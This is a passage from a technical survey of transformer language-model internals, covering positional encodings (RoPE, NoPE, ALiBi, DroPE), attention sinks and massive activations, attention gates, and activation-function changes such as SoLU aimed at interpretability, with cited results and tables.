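A network without positional embeddings (NoPE) can tell positions apart only if its tokens differ. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that if all tokens are identical, every head in a NoPE network attends uniformly and the output is the same at every position. An untrained network is close to this case because its random embeddings are all small. They also proved that its attention therefore starts out almost uniform at every layer, and that the gradients that could change this are small. At the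 start of training, the gradients that push heads to attend to the current or previous token were much smaller than under RoPE, especially in deep layers.

A NoPE network can thus build a previous-token head, but it starts slowly. The slow start may also be why NoPE failed Gu and colleagues' distance task, although the proofs show that it can represent distance.

### Inputs longer than those in training

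A network with learned absolute positions has no vector for a position that did not occur in training. RoPE can compute an angle for any position, but that angle may not have occurred in training either. For the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates, training on 4,000-token inputs covers angles up to about 0.4 radians, while an 8,000-token input reaches about 0.8.

Engineers often slow the rotation to keep the angles within the range seen in training. According to Gelberg and colleagues, any such method has to slow the low frequencies most. This hardly changes previous-token heads, which use high frequencies, but heads that attend to distant tokens based on content shift their attention to the wrong tokens. In their tests of YaRN, a popular method of this kind, perplexity stayed low on long texts, but the model retrieved distant facts no better than if they had cut the text to the length used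 in training.

In 2023, using no positional encoding (NoPE) seemed the most promising way to handle inputs longer than those seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained networks with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, mostly with up to 20 items, and tested them on up to 40. NoPE ranked first overall and the T5 bias second. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and absolute position encodings did poorly.

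Later work narrowed this result. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls a length extension from 20 to 40 extremely weak. *A Formal Framework* notes that the networks with absolute positions were never trained on the later positions. When training covers all positions, it finds absolute positions stronger than NoPE, both in theory and in experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with about a billion parameters each on computer code. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply beyond the training length of 1,024 tokens, while that of NoPE and ALiBi remained stable up to almost twice that length.

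### Mixing RoPE and NoPE

In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) at the company Cohere tested these designs at a larger scale, training models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens. Pure NoPE had a validation loss of 1.58, compared with 1.52 for RoPE, and scored lower on all five standard benchmarks. On easy science questions, for example, NoPE scored 76.9% and RoPE scored 81.1%.

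They then alternated RoPE and NoPE layers and tested retrieval by hiding one sentence, the needle, in a long document. The NoPE layers attended strongly to the needle. The RoPE layers gave it almost no attention and focused on recent tokens more than the layers of a pure RoPE model did. The training objective did not require the two kinds of layer to specialise in this way.

The two kinds of layer also influence each other. When Yang and colleagues slowed RoPE's rotation during fine-tuning by raising the base of its frequency formula from 10,000 to 4 million, the RoPE layers attended less to recent tokens. The NoPE layers do not use the base, but their attention to the needle fell by about half, from 0.077 to 0.037. The retrieval score on texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 8.04 to 6.20.

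The pure RoPE model scored 7.40 with a base of 2 million, and the mixed model with the same base scored 7.02. Alternating the layers was therefore not enough to improve retrieval. The best mixed model scored 9.56. It kept the base at 10,000 and limited its RoPE layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. The limit strengthened the division of labour between the two types of layer.

In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) also mixed the two within layers, using RoPE in some heads and NoPE in others. Their main models had between 376 million and 1 billion parameters. A ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head worked best in most comparisons. The NoPE heads more often had the target among the 64 tokens they attended to most, but they spread their attention widely. The RoPE heads were more selective and focused on nearby tokens. A head's role depended on the other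 heads as well as on its own encoding. As the share of NoPE heads rose, the RoPE heads became still more local, and some NoPE heads spread their attention widely without finding the target.

Watching only the NoPE heads may not be enough to monitor retrieval. Liu and colleagues tested the importance of each kind of head by adding random noise to one kind at a time. In models with equal numbers of both, noise in the RoPE heads hurt performance on long-context tasks more, even though the NoPE heads were better at locating the target. A head's attention pattern can therefore be a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that head.

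*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that training begins to shape the retrieval heads in the full-attention layers much earlier when the local window is smaller. Its explanation is that a large window already covers most of the useful context, which leaves the full-attention layers less to learn. Liu and colleagues found that models with a window of 128 tokens handled longer inputs well after training on inputs of 4,000 tokens, but gained less than other hybrids from further training on inputs of 32,000. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens for that second stage helped.

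### Removing RoPE late in training

If RoPE mainly helps a network learn, the finished network may not need it. Gelberg and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model with RoPE on 14 billion tokens, removed the encoding from every layer, and trained the model on 2 billion more. They call this method DroPE. The model matched the perplexity of one that used RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and reached lower perplexity than one that used NoPE throughout.

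The comparison with NoPE is especially informative because the two final models have the same architecture and saw the same number of tokens, and differ only in whether they used RoPE for most of their training. Training with RoPE led the network to a better solution that still worked after RoPE was removed. Gelberg and colleagues measured performance, not circuits, so we don't know whether the same heads still handled positional information.

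DroPE also did best at twice the training length. The table shows success rates in per cent on three retrieval tasks.

| Design | Several keys requested | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Mixed RoPE and NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

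None of these small models is reliable, and the mixed design did no better than pure NoPE. But DroPE also worked on existing models. After 20 billion tokens of further training, Llama2-7B with DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 for the better of two methods that rescale RoPE.

### Training efficiency and a numerical flaw in ALiBi

RoPE is popular in large part because it makes training more efficient. The original transformer used sinusoidal encoding, which adds fixed wave-shaped vectors to the embeddings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that a model with this encoding needs 44% more compute than one with RoPE to reach the same loss. They cite other estimates of 70% and of 10% to 30%, and expect RoPE's advantage to depend on sequence length.

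Their model had only 3.6 million parameters, and they compared the versions at a loss of 5.3 nats, a perplexity of about 200, far worse than any useful language model. The gain also depends on the rest of the design. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four modern improvements at once, including RoPE, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate estimates.

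ALiBi's reputation may have suffered from a numerical problem. For sufficiently distant tokens, its penalty makes the exponential in the softmax too small for the computer's number format, so the attention weight becomes exactly zero. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculated that in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the head with the steepest penalty gives zero weight to tokens more than about 124 places back if content makes no difference. For the head with the gentlest penalty, the limit is about 22,000 tokens. They also measured such zeros in BLOOM and two other published models.

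To measure the effect, they trained models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, with three seeds per version. One version limits the penalty so that it can't produce zeros. Another lets the penalty grow with the logarithm of distance. They tested the models on recalling a password from the start of the prompt and on finding one hidden inside a document, both within the training length of 2,048 tokens and beyond it. A perfect score is 1.

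| Design | Password at start, within | Password at start, beyond | Hidden password, within | Hidden password, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| ALiBi, limited penalty | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| ALiBi, logarithmic penalty | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| RoPE | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Preventing the zeros changed little, plausibly because a limited penalty still leaves the most distant tokens with weights of around 10⁻³⁸, which contribute almost nothing. The shape of the penalty mattered far more, though the logarithmic version improved one kind of retrieval and harmed the other. Even with its flaw, ordinary ALiBi retrieved better than RoPE at nearly the same validation loss (2.846 and 2.842).

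Schröder and colleagues note that RoPE became the standard partly because it beat ALiBi in earlier comparisons, and blind heads may have affected the comparisons that used long texts. But blind heads can't explain ALiBi's weak results in the small experiments on circuits. Huang and colleagues used sequences of 17 tokens and Gu and colleagues used at most 128, so hardly any heads would have gone blind with standard penalties.

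## Normalization, softmax and attention sinks

The apostrophe-detecting head in Gemma 7B attends by default to the marker at the start of the text, which contains nothing worth fetching. Researchers call a token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one sink, the first token, received 46.7% of the attention in a 15-billion-parameter model trained by Alibaba's Qwen team. Sink tokens often also carry massive activations, values in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing how a model is built or trained can remove either one without the other. The massive activations depended mainly on normalization, while the sinks depended on what else a head could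 do when it had nothing to fetch.

### Softmax cannot attend to nothing

Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, even if no token matches its query. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. To output almost nothing, a head needs to attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

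Suppose a text consists of a start marker with value (0, 0) and two words with values (3, 0) and (0, 2). The table shows what a head adds to the second word's stream under three sets of scores.

| Scores for marker, word 1, word 2 | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1.00, 0.67) |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.02, 0.01) |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0.007, 0.993, 0.000 | (2.98, 0.00) |

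If both words score equally, the head adds a mixture of them, although neither is relevant. Giving the marker a score of 5 makes the output almost zero. If word 1 then matches the query and scores 10, it outweighs the marker and the head copies word 1's value. The marker therefore works as a threshold that a match has to exceed.

A sink can only serve this purpose if its value vector is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a bound on its length. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most

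(δ + εV)/(1 − ε).

If the sink receives 99% of the attention, the attention output has length at most 0.05, and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 3, then the sink's value vector can have length at most about 0.08.

### Pre-norm leaves the residual stream unnormalized

Most current language models normalize with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. Leaving out a learned scale, the formula is

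RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of h. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean. The result of RMSNorm always has length √d, so no coordinate can exceed √d, which is 64 in a model of width 4,096.

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the stream after each block F has added its output:

h ← Norm(h + F(h)).

Most later models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy that the block reads:

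h ← h + F(Norm(h)).

Post-norm rescales the whole stream after every block, so extreme values can't build up. Pre-norm doesn't rescale the stream, so if one block adds 2,000 to a coordinate, that value stays until another block subtracts it.

### How a spike becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues traced this process in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the massive activations, which they call "spikes", appear in the feed-forward block of layer 2 and disappear in the feed-forward block of layer 31.

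These feed-forward blocks use SwiGLU, which computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z. The tokens that develop spikes are close to this range, so the block roughly multiplies one linear function of x by another. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic function of x. For the few coordinates that spike, a single direction s accounts for almost all of it:

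output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ(s · x)².

The amplification can be very large. After RMSNorm, an input of width 4,096 has length 64. The square is 4,096 if the input points exactly along s, but averages 1 if its direction is random. Since the spiking coordinates share nearly the same s, they spike together, in proportions set by the constants λₖ.

The first token reaches this direction easily because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map to turn almost any first token towards s. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce a spike in first position, but they rarely do so later in a text. Most of the other 113 are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed in training. Full stops and newlines can also spike because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers, much as the first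 token does.

The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle layers, whose contributions to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Each time a block reads the stream, normalization makes the spiking tokens look almost alike. Suppose a token has spikes of 2,000 and 1,000, and its other 4,094 coordinates are 1 or −1. RMSNorm turns the spikes into about 57 and 29 and the other coordinates into about 0.03 or −0.03. A second token with the same spikes but entirely different signs elsewhere becomes nearly the same vector.

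The keys of these tokens are therefore also nearly constant, and in practice they occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spiking token becomes a sink, while in other heads attention depends on the tokens' content. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks remove the spikes by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

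### Changing one component at a time

The account so far describes models that were already trained. To test which parts matter, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. They measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads that give, on average, more than 30% of their attention to a single token in the first half of a 64-token text.

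| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, SwiGLU, 32 heads of 128 dimensions) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| **Normalization** | | | |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, normalizing only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| **Feed-forward block** | | | |
| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
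| Replaced by more attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| **Head dimension** | | | |
| 32 heads of 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 heads of 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| **Positions that count towards the loss** | | | |
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| **Gate on attention, computed from the current token** | | | |
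| One value per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One value per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One value for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

Changing the normalization removed most of the spikes, left the sinks in place and did not raise perplexity. Sandwich normalization normalizes a block's output as well as its input, so no block can add a huge value in one step. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function, γ·tanh(αx) + β, that acts on each coordinate separately. A large coordinate therefore can't shrink the others, so spikes can't produce a nearly constant vector. The model still used the first token as a sink, so the sink must have formed in a different way.

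SwiGLU produced spikes efficiently but wasn't necessary for them. GELU blocks produced spikes of nearly the same size. In models with linear blocks or only attention, smaller spikes grew gradually over several layers. All of these models had more sinks than the baseline, even where the spikes were much smaller.

Small heads removed most of the sinks but raised perplexity. A model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each had the same total attention width as the baseline, but its perplexity was 10.7 instead of 10.1, a loss increase of about 0.06 nats per token. Sun and colleagues suggest that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. Small heads may also be worse at other kinds of matching, which could explain the higher loss.

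Training only on predictions late in a text had the opposite effect to the normalization changes. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when short-range context is enough. But they always measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models were never trained on predictions that early in a text, so their heads may behave differently at the positions they were trained on.

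In the experiments, adding a gate removed both the sinks and the spikes with almost no increase in perplexity, provided that each head had its own gate and that the gate depended on the current token's stream. The sink ratio was still 41.1% when the gate depended only on the token's position, and 31.1% when it depended only on the token's embedding.

Sun and colleagues report one value per setting, without the variation between random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. Doubling the learning rate alone raised the sink ratio to 51.5% (perplexity 10.0), and quadrupling it lowered the ratio to 39.2% (perplexity 10.2). The gates and head size affect sinks much more than the learning rate does. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275. They also call pre-norm the key choice behind the link between spikes and sinks, but their evidence comes from sandwich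 normalization and DynamicTanh, and none of their models used the original post-norm design.

### Do models need their outliers?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, got a very different result for DynamicTanh. In models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, it cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. The DynamicTanh model also trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate they tried, 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the standard model. Sun and colleagues used an even lower rate, 0.0003, for models with and without DynamicTanh. DynamicTanh may therefore do little harm at low learning rates but prevent training at the higher rates that work well for a standard model of this size. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

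Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that large values are useful because normalization makes each number depend on all the others. If a model makes one coordinate very large, RMSNorm shrinks the rest. Similarly, a high attention score for a sink reduces the weight softmax gives every other token. The large value itself contributes little. In outlier coordinates, the learned scale after RMSNorm can be as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1.

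To test this, they capped the values in the residual stream during training. With a cap of 100 or less, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, it succeeded, but the final loss was 0.006 higher. With gated attention, the model trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its loss was 0.003 higher. A standard model thus depends on its outliers, but gated attention can perform much of the same function.

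Their gate reduced the largest activation only from about 6,000 to 2,800, while the gates of Sun and colleagues reduced it nearly twentyfold. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining large activations to a different kind of outlier, a few coordinates that are large for almost every token. These outliers also appear in released models that have a substitute for sinks, such as Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS. Adding another gate after each RMSNorm lowered the largest activation to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

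### Why the position of the gate matters

The gate that Qiu, Wang and colleagues recommend multiplies each head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where X is the current token's normalized stream, W is learned and σ is the sigmoid function. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. In the three-token example, a gate of 0.02 would reduce the output of (1.00, 0.67) to (0.02, 0.01) without a sink.

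They compared many variants in models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.5 billion, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
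| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below ½ | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Two of these gates greatly reduced massive activations but left about 30% of the attention on the first token. A gate shared across heads can't turn off one head and leave another on. A gate on the values depends on the attended token, so it can't block that token for one query but not another. Sun and colleagues also found that massive activations fell but the sink remained when all heads used a single gate value. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations in these models either.

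Removing the sink can't be the only reason that gates lower the loss. The gate that never falls below ½ barely changed the sink, yet it improved perplexity from 6.026 to 5.900. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between the value and output matrices. Extra parameters don't fully explain the gain either. The per-channel gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more query heads gave a perplexity of 5.953, and the per-head gate achieved most of the improvement with 1.6 million. The gates added less than 2% to running time.

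The benefit was largest on long texts. Gated and ungated 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on texts of 32,000 tokens scored 79.8 and 79.5 at that length on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the rotation of queries and keys, but offer no rigorous explanation.

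A gate helps only if it learns to close during training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) trained models with about a million parameters on a retrieval task. A per-channel gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. In the ungated model, that attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three seeds, so the experiment can't show whether the gate affected the sink. The gate stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the large Qwen model.

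The same study found a clearer effect from the training objective. When only the final answer counted towards the loss, the ungated model gave 4.9% of its attention to the first token, and its retrieval accuracy didn't fall. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a softmax model needs a sink less when it doesn't have to predict at every position. The large gated models also had to predict at every position, yet they hardly used a sink.

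### An explicit option to attend to nothing

Another solution is to add an imaginary token to the softmax. It has a learned score b for each head and a value of exactly zero, so the weights on the real tokens become

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)).

In the three-token example, if b were 5 and all three real scores were 0, the imaginary token would get 98% of the weight. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses this design. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compares this design with gates on the values in models with 10 to 350 million parameters. Most of the loss comparisons used three seeds. The table shows results from one seed at 124 million parameters. Its last column gives the average length of the first token's value vector, before any gate, divided by the average length of later tokens' value vectors.

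| Design | Attention to first token | Attention to imaginary token | Relative length of first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0% | – | 0.42 |
| Gate on values, based on their length | 3.7% | – | 0.65 |
| Gate on values, based on their direction | 7.1% | – | ordinary |
| Imaginary token | 0.5% | 31% | 0.99 |

The standard model shrank the first token's value vector, as the theory of do-nothing sinks predicts. With the imaginary token, the model no longer did this, and the first token became an ordinary one. With the direction-based gate, the sink remained, but its value vector had normal length and the gate suppressed it. This agrees with the Qwen result for gates on values.

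The heads gave the imaginary token five times as much attention as the standard model gave its first token. The standard model gave 36% of its attention to the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors, compared with 20% in the model with the imaginary token. Heads in the standard model may therefore have kept their output small by attending to these tokens as well as the first one. If so, attention to the first token understates how often a head has nothing to retrieve.

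The imaginary token lowered loss only slightly, by 0.019 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.005 at 124 million. At 350 million the average reduction was 0.010, but the three seeds gave 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003. The share of attention on the imaginary token grew from 12% in the smallest models to 54% in the largest. Wang suggests that larger standard models gain less from having this option built in because they imitate it better through their sinks.

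### When softmax makes a sink necessary

These experiments show that models can do without sinks, but Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require them. In the task in the proof, each text starts with a marker that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. The apostrophe head in Gemma behaves similarly.

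The one-layer theorem holds for every setting of the weights. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level below which the model must give the marker at least 1 − ε of its attention at every non-trigger position, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

If a model gave ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But the model averages the same value vectors at the trigger, and if they were almost zero, it couldn't tell different contents apart. The marker is the only token whose value vector can be zero without losing information the task needs.

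For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo found this in trained models too. In a network with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none. Ran-Milo also proved that a single layer can solve the task without any sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1. Trained ReLU models formed no sinks.

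The proof and the experiments are consistent because they concern different architectures. A gate on the output lets a head add zero wherever it attends, so the theorem doesn't apply, as Ran-Milo points out. The imaginary token keeps the softmax but takes over the marker's role, so the sink still exists outside the text. A gate on the values depends only on the attended token, so if it blocks an ordinary token's value when one position attends to it, it also blocks that value when the trigger does. The proof's argument therefore still applies, which may be why gates on values left sinks in both studies.

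The theorem shows why a model needs a sink, but not how the model builds one, and it does not involve massive activations. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes a sink circuit in models with learned query biases and absolute positions. Each component of this circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures. In the terms used earlier for previous-token heads, softmax can make a sink necessary, while the spike is a preferred way of building one in a pre-norm model.

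The proof requires a nearly perfect answer on one artificial task, so we can't use it to calculate how many sinks a language model needs. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, softmax models with the same perplexity had very different sink ratios.

### When massive activations appear in training

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's dimensions predict when its massive activations develop. They used nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and at least 37 snapshots of each. At every layer, they divided the largest activation by the median and averaged this ratio over ten texts.

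No model had massive activations before training. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. In most middle layers, the ratio kept rising throughout the 143,000 training steps. In the first few and last few layers, it typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. One formula fitted both patterns closely:

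f(t) = A·e^(−λx)·log x + K, where x = γt + t₀.

Here t is the training step, K is the level the ratio approaches, λ controls the decay and γ stretches or compresses the curve in time. The researchers fitted the five constants for each of 188 layers. They then trained standard prediction methods to estimate each constant from the layer's depth and the model's dimensions, such as its width and number of heads. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

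| Constant | Meaning | Best R² on held-out layers |
|---|---|---|
| K | Eventual level | 0.85 |
| λ | Rate of decay | 0.66 |
| A | Size of the rise | 0.48 |
| t₀ | Shift in time | 0.45 |
| γ | Speed, which strongly affects when the peak comes | 0.06 |

The dimensions predict the eventual level, K, well but barely predict γ, the constant that most influences when the peak occurs. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues suggest that timing may depend on the optimizer or the order of the data. The result for K is tentative, because many middle layers were still rising when training ended and their eventual level had to be extrapolated. The 188 layers also come from only nine models of one family, whose dimensions vary little relative to one another.

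They found that models with fewer heads for their width tend to have a higher K, and a controlled experiment supports this. When Sun and colleagues kept the total attention width fixed and went from 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 32 heads of 128, the largest activation rose from 1,205 to 3,818.

### Whether removing sinks makes models easier to interpret

None of these studies shows that a model without sinks or massive activations is easier to interpret. They measure loss, benchmark scores, attention patterns and, in some cases, tolerance of low-precision arithmetic, but not whether researchers can find circuits faster or explain more of a model's behaviour. The argument that such a model would be easier to interpret rests mainly on attention maps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* and Ran-Milo both cite work by Guo and colleagues for the point that sinks dominate these maps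 and distort analyses based on them.

A cleaner attention map can still be misread. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink that look identical in an attention map. One has a tiny value vector and lets the head do nothing. The other has a value vector of normal length and sends the same information to many parts of the image. In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, the do-nothing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and the broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones.

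The researchers distinguished do-nothing sinks from broadcasting sinks by the length of the sink's value vector and by whether the head added nearly the same vector everywhere. They checked this distinction by intervening on the values. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did change it. Adding gates eliminated the detectable do-nothing sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. An analyst could not tell from the attention maps alone which kind remained. These experiments used only image models, so it is unclear whether gates have the same effect in language models.

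Gates also give analysts something new to check. A head can attend strongly to a relevant word while its gate is almost closed, so almost nothing reaches the residual stream. The attention map would then suggest a connection that the model hardly uses. The imaginary token could be more helpful, because its weight directly shows how much a head abstains at each token. Wang used this weight to explain why some models resisted noise injected into short value vectors. At 124 million parameters, moderate noise raised the loss by 0.110 nats in the standard model but by only 0.021 in the model with the imaginary token, because that model's heads attended less to the corrupted values.

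## Activation functions and normalization changed to make networks easier to read

Designers add gates and imaginary tokens mainly to improve performance, so any gain in readability is a side effect. Other researchers have changed a component specifically to make networks easier to analyse, then checked whether the analysis improved. Softmax Linear Units encourage each neuron to have one meaning, bilinear layers let analysts read a layer's computation from its weights, and removing LayerNorm makes the effects of components add up exactly. All three changes raised the loss only slightly. But Softmax Linear Units may have hidden some features while exposing others, and removing LayerNorm disabled neurons that the original models used.

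### Softmax Linear Units

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the nonlinearity that the feed-forward block applies to its neurons. The common choice, GELU, is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the block:

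SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Neurons now compete, because a high value for one lowers the softmax weight of the others. The table shows the effect on four neurons.

| Input | Softmax weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

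A lone strong neuron keeps 87% of its value. Two equally strong neurons each lose about half, and a pattern spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. In a block with thousands of neurons, an evenly spread pattern would almost disappear. This creates pressure during training to put an important feature on a single neuron.

Models with SoLU at first performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which removed this gap. At every size, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. In most cases the difference was at most 0.01 nats. Training was less than 1% slower.

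To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly. Raters counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

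In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. These shares are based on 240 neurons of each kind, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize, but the benefit may also shrink with size. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so part of the gain came from the normalization.

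The new models also helped the researchers understand neurons in early layers, where they had made almost no progress before. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, one neuron responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text. Neurons in such a model affect the output directly, so the researchers could confirm this from the neuron's weights. Those weights raised the scores of random-looking strings and lowered the scores of common English words.

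### How LayerNorm can restore hidden features

The extra LayerNorm complicates these results because its output doesn't depend on the scale of its input. Suppose a feature spreads over two of four neurons, with values 1, 1, 0, 0. SoLU shrinks them to 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0, and LayerNorm turns these into 1, 1, −1, −1. In the first example, LayerNorm gives the lone strong neuron a value of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The two output vectors have the same length, so the spread-out feature can affect the rest of the network as much as the feature on a single neuron.

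The denominator of the softmax scales every neuron by the same amount, so LayerNorm cancels it completely:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x)).

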